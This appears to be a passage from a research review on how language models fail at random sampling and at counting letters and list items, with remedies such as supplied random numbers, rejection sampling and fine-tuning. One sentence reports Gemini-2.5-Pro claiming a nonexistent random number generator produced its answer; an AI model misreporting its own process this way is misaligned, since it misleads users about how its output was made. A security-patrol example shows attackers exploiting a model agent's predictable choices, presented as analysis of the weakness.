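Ansari (2026) confirmed the contrast in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by calculating the probability of every number in a range from the token probabilities, without drawing samples. In all 15 pairs of models that could be compared, the instruction-tuned version was further from uniform than the base version. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma-3-4b's total variation distance from uniform was 0.135 in the base version and 0.966 in the tuned version, close to the maximum of 0.967. With "Answer: " already filled in, the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places.

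People choose numbers in a similar way. When surveys asked 1,770 people for a digit, 28% said 7. One psychological explanation is that people want their answer to look spontaneous, so they avoid the ends of the range and even numbers. Ansari found that tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest number. They also chose multiples of ten at most 12% as often as uniform random draws would, which the explanation for people doesn't cover. Base models chose them roughly as often as random draws would.

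Models are sometimes biased towards a position in the list rather than a particular outcome. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", they tended to choose "up". When the list was "up, down, left, right, fire", they tended to choose "left" and "right". The words chosen most were third in the first list and third and fourth in the second, so a bias towards the middle would explain both results.

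Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, then tried values up to 10, but the samples still failed the tests. This happens because temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens. If "heads" has a probability of 0.999 against "tails" at T = 1, it still has 0.97 at T = 2 and 0.67 at T = 10. By that point, thousands of irrelevant tokens have also become more likely, making the output incoherent. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o already produced garbled text for three of the distributions at a temperature of 1.2.

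Reasoning didn't reliably help models match the requested distribution. Models often described the distribution correctly in their reasoning and then gave one of their usual answers. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote that its random number generator had produced a 3, although it had no such generator, and then answered 8. Xiao and colleagues asked for explanations of up to 500 words before each flip and found no consistent improvement across models.

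### A security patrol that an attacker can predict

Gu and colleagues constructed an example in which poor sampling causes harm. A model acts as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A, B, C or D, on each request. It is prompted to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker can't exploit a pattern. The attacker watches many inspections, then attacks one server and succeeds if the agent is inspecting a different one.

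If the agent inspects server i with probability pᵢ, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least, so the best attack succeeds with probability

1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

An even patrol makes every pᵢ equal to 0.25 and limits the attacker to 75%. No patrol can do better, since four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 0.25.

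Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attack on D would therefore succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 30% for an attack on C. The best attack also succeeded 99.9% of the time against Gemini-3.5 Flash and 96.6% against Gemini-3 Flash.

An attacker who chose a server at random would still succeed 75% of the time against any of these patrols, because the heavily guarded servers offset the neglected ones. The damage comes entirely from the patrols' predictability, so a test with random attacks would miss the problem.

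### Where models put the correct answers in quizzes

Language models can also place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice quizzes, so students who notice the pattern can score well without knowing the material. Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 medical questions in separate calls, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. None of the six did so. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

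The favourite position for the correct answer varies with the model family. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) tested ten language models on school subjects and news articles. In the school questions, Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all of them rarely used D. Removing the letters didn't fix this, and the correct answer came first even more often.

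Telling models to balance the answers worked better in this study than in the one by Zhao and colleagues, particularly for reasoning models. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro spread the answers almost evenly on news questions. This is probably because Tang and colleagues apparently had the models write many questions in one response, so a model could see where it had put the earlier answers, which it can't do when each question is written in a separate call.

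Models seem to start choosing the position of the correct answer before they write the options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity while the models were writing the question, and it predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance. When the researchers changed this activity in Llama-3.2-3B, the correct answer moved from A to B in just over 22% of cases at best. For most quizzes, an easier solution is to have a program shuffle the finished options and update the answer key.

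### Why batch sampling looks better

Balancing against earlier output also explains much of the advantage of batch sampling in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. If a model has written three heads and one tail, those flips are part of the text it is continuing, so it can make tails more likely next and bring the totals closer to equal. With independent sampling, the same starting preference applies to every draw, so making more calls measures that preference more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

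The correction that improves the totals breaks independence. If draws are independent, earlier results don't change the chances of the next one:

P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = P(xₙ)

A model that makes tails more likely after a run of heads violates this rule. In the extreme case, it alternates heads and tails for 20 flips. The series has ten of each, so its χ² is 0, the best possible score, yet anyone who sees the first flip can predict the other 19. The tests that Zhao and colleagues used ignore the order of the draws, so a pass with batch sampling shows that the overall shares were about right but doesn't show that the draws were random.

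Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined the order of the flips that models produced. Eight fair flips change from one side to the other 3.5 times on average, but most of the models they tested produced around five changes, even at higher temperatures. People also switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Llama-3 began 97% of its series with heads, tails, heads, heads.

The models are unlikely to be simply copying this habit. In large samples of web text and Wikipedia, the researchers found no usable series of ten or more flips, and the habit persisted when they described the task without mentioning coins. When asked to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, one version of Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time. In a real trial, a doctor who noticed this could often guess the next patient's group.

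Gu and colleagues found an even stronger pattern in Gemini-2.5-Pro, which repeated its digits in a cycle of ten during batch sampling. The first and second numbers of each batch also did not follow the target distribution across many batches. A program that keeps only the first number from each response therefore has the same problems as independent sampling.

Models often write the wrong number of values when asked for a very long batch. In a separate test of two models, Zhao and colleagues found that the distance from the target rose steadily after about 1,000 draws, although a larger sample should reduce it.

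### Supplying a random number or a code tool

The simplest remedy is to get the randomness from somewhere other than the model. An ordinary program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and adds it to the prompt, and the model converts it into an outcome:

1. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as wide as the outcome's probability. For the four servers, A gets 0 to 0.25, B 0.25 to 0.50, C 0.50 to 0.75 and D 0.75 to 1.
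2. It finds the interval that contains u. If u = 0.639, the answer is C.
3. For the next draw, the program supplies a new number.

The same steps work for uneven odds. If left has a probability of 0.2, right 0.4, up 0.3 and down 0.1, the intervals end at 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so 0.639 gives "up". The model only has to do arithmetic, which suits it much better than making random choices.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed for random digits when they were given a number to convert. To pass for draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), they needed at least 8 billion, because that conversion is harder. The four largest models had identical scores on the digits, presumably because they converted the same supplied numbers in the same correct way.

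A program that can draw the random number u could often choose the outcome itself. Giving the number to the model is most useful when only the model has the options or their odds, for example because it has worked them out while reading a document.

A model can also write and run code that calls a random number generator. These generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a code tool, the models wrote reasonable code but didn't set a seed. The results barely varied, probably because the software environment started every call with the same seed.

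Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini-3.0-Pro, which followed the instruction reliably. Gemini-2.5 models sometimes left out the time-based seed. Calls made at almost the same moment could still give biased results because their seeds were too similar. The team recommends a generator that keeps running between calls, so each request gets the next number in a single sequence.

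### Verbalized rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a standard statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Xiao and colleagues wrote it out as a prompt. A program flips a fair coin and gives the model the result and the odds of the coin it should imitate. The model then accepts or rejects the flip, and if it rejects it, the program flips again.

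Suppose the target coin lands on heads with probability p = 0.3, while the program's coin has q = 0.5. The method first finds the largest ratio between the target and proposed probabilities:

M = max(p/q, (1 − p)/(1 − q)) = max(0.6, 1.4) = 1.4

The acceptance probabilities are then

- heads: p / (M·q) = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43
- tails: (1 − p) / (M·(1 − q)) = 0.7 / 0.7 = 1

Of 1,000 proposed flips, about 500 are heads and 500 are tails. The model should accept 214 of the heads and all of the tails. That leaves 714 flips, of which 214, or 30%, are heads.

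Accepting heads 43% of the time is itself a random choice, but errors in that choice matter less than errors in a direct draw. If the model accepts heads 53% of the time instead, about 264 of 764 accepted flips are heads, or 34.6%. That is 4.6 percentage points above the 30% target, whereas the same ten-point error in a direct draw would have given 40% heads.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target coins, from 0% to 100% heads, with 100 accepted flips for each. Llama-3.1-70B's average error per coin fell from about 20 percentage points with direct sampling to about 6 with rejection sampling (totals of 19.81 and 6.08 across all coins, on a 0-to-1 scale). Even a perfect sampler would average an error of about 3 points with only 100 flips, so rejection sampling removed most of the avoidable error. The other three models also improved.

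Part of the gain came from the new wording and the rest from the method itself. When the researchers used the new prompt but always proposed the same side, so that the program contributed no randomness, the errors still fell to 11.86. For a fair target coin, the model contributes nothing, because both acceptance probabilities are 1 and the result is the program's flip.

### Random strings and dual-seed comparison

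Other methods try to get all of the randomness from the model's own text. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and then derive an outcome from it. The results improve with longer reasoning, and the method works best with highly capable models.

The random strings that language models write aren't very random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random strings from an alphabet of 95 characters. All six favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2" across separate calls.

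Their own method, dual-seed comparison, uses two strings so that shared preferences largely cancel. The model writes two strings of 16 characters, shuffles each one and compares them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher number in the standard character code, and 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, however uneven, neither is more likely to be higher. Only ties disturb the balance, because they count as 0:

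P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

With ties at 10% of positions, for example, a 1 has a probability of 0.45.

For example, suppose the shuffled strings are only four characters long, "K7mP" and "x2Qa", with character codes 75, 55, 109, 80 and 120, 50, 81, 97. The comparisons give 0, 1, 1, 0. The binary number 0110 is 6, and dividing by 2⁴ = 16 gives u = 0.375. The model then uses u as it would a supplied random number, so in the server example it would inspect B.

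Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions. They compared the sizes of the errors rather than counting passes, because tests on large samples can reject even small deviations. Dual-seed comparison had the smallest maximum gap in cumulative shares in 24 of 25 cases. A simplified version also spread the correct answers in quizzes written by Qwen3.5-9B almost evenly, with 24% to 26% at each position, whereas direct requests had put 64% of them at C.

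Some error remained, with Claude Opus 4.6's maximum gap ranging from 0.121 to 0.216, while a perfect sampler's would be below 0.096 in 95% of tests of this size. Most of the remaining error was already present in the comparison of the two strings, and using strings from a program reduced it. The cancellation depends on the two strings being independent, which is hard to guarantee when the model can see the first while writing the second. The method also needs far more text than a direct answer. The paper that introduced it warns against using it for security, which rules it out for a real server patrol.

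### Training for controlled randomness

Training can change the probabilities themselves. Ordinary rewards don't suit this task, because they score one answer at a time and either side of a coin is a valid answer. Giving a whole group of draws one shared score doesn't work with a common training method either, because the method subtracts the group's average reward from each draw's reward, which leaves zero for every draw and gives the model nothing to learn from.

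Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solved this by rewarding each draw according to how rare its outcome was among the others in its group:

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other draws)

Suppose the target is 30% heads, but a group of 11 draws has eight heads and three tails. For each head, seven of the other ten draws are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.8. For each tail, two of the other ten are tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = +1.0. Training then makes heads less likely and tails more likely. This effect weakens as the shares approach their targets.

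The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Before training, it gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin with a stated chance of 0.5%. After training, it gave 4.1%, a large improvement but still about eight times the correct value. For types of distribution that hadn't appeared in training, the median total variation distance was still 0.38 after a correction for sampling noise.

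*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used direct examples instead of rewards to train 12 models to produce random numbers from 24 types of distribution. The models also improved on six types held back from training, and some of the benefit carried over to ordinary language. Before training, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week. Training reduced this to roughly 40%, compared with the 14% expected from an even choice. The clearest drawback was that the trained models did worse on school-level arithmetic word problems.

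## Counting letters in a word

A letter count has only one right answer, unlike a coin flip. The best-known letter-counting question is "How many r's are in the word strawberry?", which GPT-4o and many other models got wrong in 2024. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) credits the example to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who posted about it under the label "jagged intelligence".

The question became famous because the same models did well on much harder tests. In Xu and Ma's tests, Llama 3 solved 78.9% of a standard set of school maths problems, but when they asked how often a given letter appeared in each of 500 English words, it was right only 34.6% of the time. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, apparently even had the internal name "strawberry" before its release, according to Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn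 to Count Letters?*

### Adding up the letters in each token

Tokenizers commonly split "strawberry" into str | aw | berry. The model receives a code for each token, not its letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned from its training text that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. The answer is then 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Tokenizers split "strawberry" differently. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, give GPT-4o's split as st | raw | berry, where the r's also add up correctly (0 + 1 + 2 = 3). Conde and colleagues print str | raw | berry, with counts of 1, 1 and 2. This must be a misprint, because those tokens spell "strrawberry", which has four r's.

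The sum is exact for any split, because each letter of a word belongs to exactly one token. If n(c, t) is the number of times letter c appears in token t, then

n(c, word) = n(c, t₁) + n(c, t₂) + … + n(c, tₖ)

Splitting a word into tokens therefore makes counting its letters harder but not impossible. The model has to get the letter count of every token right, so small error rates compound. If it got the count right for 95% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would get every count right in a three-token word only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

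Not every question about letters has this property. The number of different letters in a word isn't the sum of the numbers in its tokens, because the same letter can appear in several of them:

| | str | aw | berry | Sum | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of r's | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of different letters | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

Researchers disagree about why models get such a simple count wrong. Some think splitting text into tokens hides the letters from the model. Others think models are bad at counting even when they can identify the letters, or that a model computes the right count but fails to carry it through to its answer.

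### Giving each letter its own token

If tokenization obscures individual letters, models should count better when each letter has its own token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, giving GPT-4o mini 1,000 random strings of a's and b's for each of three length ranges. In a plain string, the tokenizer usually merges two to four letters into one token. Adding spaces or commas between the letters puts them in separate tokens, although a letter can share its token with the space or comma beside it. Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas in between, gives it a token of its own.

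The researchers asked for the answer either directly or step by step, with instructions to write a running count. The table gives the percentage of correct counts for the letter a:

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, step by step | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
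| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

The format mattered most when the model counted step by step. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can count before it writes anything. Writing a running count removes that limit, but only helps if the model identifies the letters correctly. In long plain strings, where it often failed to do so, step-by-step counting was less accurate than a direct answer. All the errors the team analysed for those strings were undercounts, as one would expect if the model missed some of the a's inside a token such as "abaa".

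Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. Counting step by step, it got the number of a's right in 50.6% of the long plain strings and 91.4% of those with commas. Accuracy was slightly lower with quotation marks, at 87.3%, possibly because they made the working much longer.

This was a true experiment, since the researchers changed the input and kept the task the same. But besides changing the tokens, the separators marked where each item began, which could help a model keep its place in a long string.

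Xu and Ma left the text of the question unchanged but forced the tokenizer to split the word into single letters. The open models they tested did no better than with ordinary tokens, and some did worse. Adding dashes, spaces or commas between the letters didn't reliably help either.

Single-letter tokens are an unusual input for these models, which could hide a benefit of splitting words into letters. Xu and Ma's other results make this less likely, because the models were only slightly less accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative when the text was split this way.

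The two studies may disagree because they used different material. Ordinary words and their spellings appear often in training data, but training probably does little to teach a model how many a's are in a meaningless token such as "abaa". Zhang and colleagues also found their largest gains when models counted step by step, which Xu and Ma didn't ask for in their comparison. Together, the results suggest that tokens are a serious obstacle in unfamiliar strings but don't fully explain the errors on ordinary words.

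### Errors on repeated letters

Fu and colleagues studied the pattern of errors to find their cause. They asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word as wrong if any count was wrong. The prompt used "strawberry" as its example and gave the correct number of r's. GPT-4o made the fewest mistakes, failing on 17% of the words, while most of the models failed on more than half.

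The models seldom listed letters that weren't in the word, and were usually right about letters that appeared once. Most errors involved repeated letters, which the models tended to undercount. For letters that appeared exactly twice, the error rate was about the same whether or not both were in the same token. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting, not tokens.

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) reached a similar conclusion about counting with a much larger test, built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. Seven models averaged 50.3% accuracy across four tasks, two on counting and two on finding a letter's position. Counting a given letter was the easiest, at 77.3% on average and 89.5% for GPT-4o. The models averaged 48.0% for counting how many different letters a string contains, 43.6% for finding a letter's first position and 32.4% for finding its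 last.

Both teams calculated how closely properties of a word were related to errors or correct answers. The first column below gives the range across the eight models that Fu and colleagues tested, where a positive value means more errors. The second gives the average for letter counting across the seven models that Uzan and Pinter tested, where a negative value means fewer correct answers.

| Property | Correlation with errors | Correlation with correct answers |
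|---|---|---|
| Repetition of letters | 0.45 to 0.72 | −0.31 |
| Length of the word | 0.40 to 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.05 |

Fu and colleagues measured repetition as the number of letters in the word minus the number of different letters, while Uzan and Pinter used the number of times the letter in question appears in the word. In both studies, repetition mattered more than the number of tokens.

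These are only correlations, and they are limited evidence about tokens, partly because the number of tokens is a poor measure of how well they hide letters. When a word is split into more, shorter tokens, its letters may be easier to recover, but the model has to add up counts across the tokens. These two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even if tokens matter a great deal.

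A default answer could also explain why models make more errors on repeated letters. A model that always answered "1" without counting would be right about every letter that appears once and wrong about every letter that appears more than once. Some small models nearly do this.

Tokens matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. Uzan and Pinter found that GPT-4o's accuracy at finding positions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and that token length predicted accuracy better than any other property they measured. A model could correctly report that "berry" contains two r's without being able to identify them as the third and fourth letters.

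Models miscount common letters more often than rare ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a common letter is more likely to appear several times in a word. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in random strings where every letter was equally likely, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. With quotation marks and strings of 80 to 100 letters, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters are harder to pick out because the model associates them with more meanings; for example, "a" is also a word.

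### Looking for the count inside the model

Wrong answers alone can't show whether a model ever had the right count, so Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 12 open models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with their next token. On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while those of Llama spread their answers almost evenly.

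The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. At each layer, a probe predicted the letter count from the activity at the word's last token. The test words were different from the training words, so the probes couldn't have memorised them. Probe accuracy was above 80% at most layers in all the models, even though the models' own answers were little better than guesses. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to have been lost by then.

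They then used a method called the logit lens to find out when the wrong answer took over. Normally, a model converts only the activity of its final layer into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point. For prompts that the model got wrong, the researchers tracked the gap

Δₚ = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

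In the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong answer's lead in probability over the correct answer grew by about 30 percentage points on average. An increase of that size would occur if the wrong answer "1" rose from 0.45 to 0.60 while the correct answer "2" fell from 0.40 to 0.25. The average increase in Llama-3.2-3B was about 7 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the correct count in favour of a simpler strategy, such as always answering "1".

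This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers included only prompts with wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive by the end. A late increase shows when the model came to favor the wrong answer, but it may never have been close to giving the right one. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use.

A third method, activation patching, tests cause and effect by changing the network's activity. The researchers ran a clean prompt, such as one asking for the a's in "apple", and a corrupted one asking for the p's. They then copied the activity at one place in the network from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured how far this brought back the clean prompt's answer:

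restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ is the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of its two main rivals. If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after copying, the copying has restored half of the difference between the two runs. A negative result means the copied activity pushed the model further from the correct answer.

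The team found no single part of the network that carried the letter count to the end of the prompt. One component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. But the team used patching only on clean prompts where the model already leaned towards the correct answer, not on the failures they had examined with the logit lens. They also didn't test whether weakening the last layers would make the models count better, which would be much stronger evidence of suppression.

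A probe could also partly predict the count from the length of the word, because words with three r's tend to be longer than words with one. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) checked for this in 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they chose the words so that length, repetition and the letter being counted didn't help predict the count, most of the models still contained some information about it.

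Their other results also show that tokens don't completely hide a word's letters from a model. In all 16 models, the activity at a word's own tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters, even when the prompt contained no question about them. About 70% of this information was already present when the tokens entered the network. Asking a question, such as what the last letter was, added information in the later layers, and the increase was greater in larger models. The later layers can therefore add information about letters as well as lose it, and what Datta and colleagues found in small models may not hold for much larger ones.

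### Spelling, fine-tuning and code

Models count letters much better when they write out their working. Every form of step-by-step reasoning that Xu and Ma tried raised accuracy substantially, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. When a model spells a word out letter by letter, each letter usually gets its own token, so the model can count the letters in its own text instead of recalling which letters each token contains.

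Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task, also works. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o to count r's, a's or m's, then tested them on 7,790 other words. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
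| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated errors on the trained letter without changing the tokens. This is the clearest evidence that a model can count letters accurately from ordinary tokens, which should be possible because a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens.

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, but that alone wouldn't explain why it also became much better at counting m's. Perhaps it already had a good deal of information about the letters in its tokens, and the training taught it to use that information. But if this skill were general, training on the other letters should also have reduced the errors in counting a's, and those errors stayed almost unchanged.

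Fine-tuning a model on one counting task can also make it worse at others. Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 to count a given letter, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%. Its accuracy at counting all the letters in a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and at counting different letters from 57.8% to 35.0%.

The simplest practical solution is to have the model write code. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved the counting tasks perfectly when asked to write Python, because the program works on characters rather than tokens. The same models still made mistakes when they answered in ordinary text.

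### Letter counting in 2026

By 2026, most of these failures had disappeared in leading models that could reason before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used letter counting to check the reasoning settings of six models in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a study of online shopping. They asked five questions 100 times per model and setting. Two were about "raspberry", including one about a letter it doesn't contain, and three were about invented words such as "waspbewwy". Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it set to high.

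The last column of this table gives the percentage of answers in which the model visibly spelled out the word even though reasoning was off:

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, high reasoning | Spelled out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 100 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 | 96.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 100 | 67.8 |
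| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With reasoning off, the three best models were the ones that spelled out the word most often. Turning reasoning off removed only their hidden reasoning, and they did the same work in their answers. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would count if they had to answer immediately.

With reasoning off, the GPT models almost never spelled out the word, and their results varied much more. GPT-5.4 counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly in 95 of 100 calls but miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100. GPT-5.4-mini got "raspberry" right only five times. The test had only five questions, so these results don't establish the models' error rates for words in general.

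Leading models no longer make the strawberry mistake with reasoning on. At the high setting, all six counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly in every call, and GPT-5.4-mini made all 20 of the errors across the five questions. The high error rates from 2024 no longer apply to such models either. But a model that has to answer immediately can still fail on an unfamiliar word. This matters for classifiers, because when a class probability is taken from the first token, the model can't spell anything out first. GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" wrong every time, so sampling the answer repeatedly wouldn't have helped.

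Models may also fail to answer an easy question correctly every time, even if they get it right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Even a low error rate can cause such a drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

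The exam's questions aren't typical of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong. Letter counting can explain only a small part of the failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which leaves at most 27% for all text tasks, including letter counting, arithmetic and logic. One published example asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign, but it mainly tests whether the model can read the image.

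## Counting items in a list

A language model may receive "berry" as a single token, which hides the two r's, but each item in a list such as "apple, banana, cherry" has at least one token to itself. Asking a model to count list items therefore tests its counting with much less interference from tokenization than asking it to count letters.

### Measuring how far a model can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used a very simple list, the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. They asked the model how many times the letter occurred and told it to reply with a single integer. Each test started with one item and added one at a time, with one question at each length. Only exact answers counted as correct.

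The first mistake is a poor measure of a model's limit because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was exactly right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead looked for the length k that best divides the results into a part that is mostly right and a part that is mostly wrong. They call it the counting capacity. If the model is right at c₁ of the first k lengths and c₂ of the other n − k, its accuracies are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the results is

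ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the k with the highest ℓ(k), if p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. ℓ must also be more than ln n higher with the division at k than with a single accuracy for all lengths. If any of these conditions fails, the test has found no limit.

Suppose a model counts lists of 1 to 60 items, one list of each length. It makes mistakes at lengths 20 and 35, and at every length above 50 except 55. Fitting separate accuracies up to 50 and above it, 48/50 and 1/10, gives a log-likelihood of ℓ = −11.6. Fitting a single accuracy of 49/60 gives ℓ = −28.6. The improvement of 16.9 is well above the threshold of ln 60 = 4.1, so the model's capacity is 50, even though its first mistake came at 20.

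### The limits of 205 models

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test could have continued to 3,000. Some reasoning models used up their allowed output before they reached a clear limit, so their results are only lower bounds. These are some of the others:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
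|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72 | 72 |

Newer models are not reliably better, as the Claude and GPT results show. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those from 2026, while the amount of text a typical model accepts grew about 80-fold. The tests didn't include the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2. Small differences between models mean little, because results for the same model can differ by 20% to 30% from one test to another.

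Counting fails abruptly as lists get longer. Claude Fable 5 made only a few isolated errors on lists of up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Five further tests of lengths around this limit put the limit between 328 and 341 items. In the combined results of those tests, accuracy fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345.

Models can copy lists that are too long for them to count. Claude Sonnet 5 copied lists of up to 448 items exactly, about five times its counting capacity. On longer lists, it started to duplicate items.

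### Separators and lost hundreds

How many items some models can count depends on the separator, whereas a general counting procedure would add one for each item, whatever the item or separator looked like. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 items separated by commas, 42 separated by spaces and only 19 separated by a section sign (§). The section sign reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity from 370 items to 42, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's only from 351 to 349.

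Dai and Fan compared 16 models on 11 list formats, each a combination of item and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between formats for 6%. The remaining 18% was a mix of noise and effects specific to particular pairings of model and format. A model that counts well in one format therefore usually counts well in others, but an unusual separator can still greatly reduce its capacity. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models.

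The wrong answers also follow patterns. Many differ from the correct count by a constant amount, usually between one and five items. In lists of more than about 100 items, errors of exactly 50 or 100 are also common. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 197 for a list of 297 items. Of its 47 wrong answers beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

The model also came up exactly 100 short when it wrote its answer in words, so the error did not come from writing the digits. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, whereas guessing would be right at about 24. A tally that occasionally skipped an item would not lose exactly 100 so often. The model may count in blocks and lose a block, possibly in the reasoning it writes before answering. Gemma-4-26B answered immediately, and its most common error was exactly ten.

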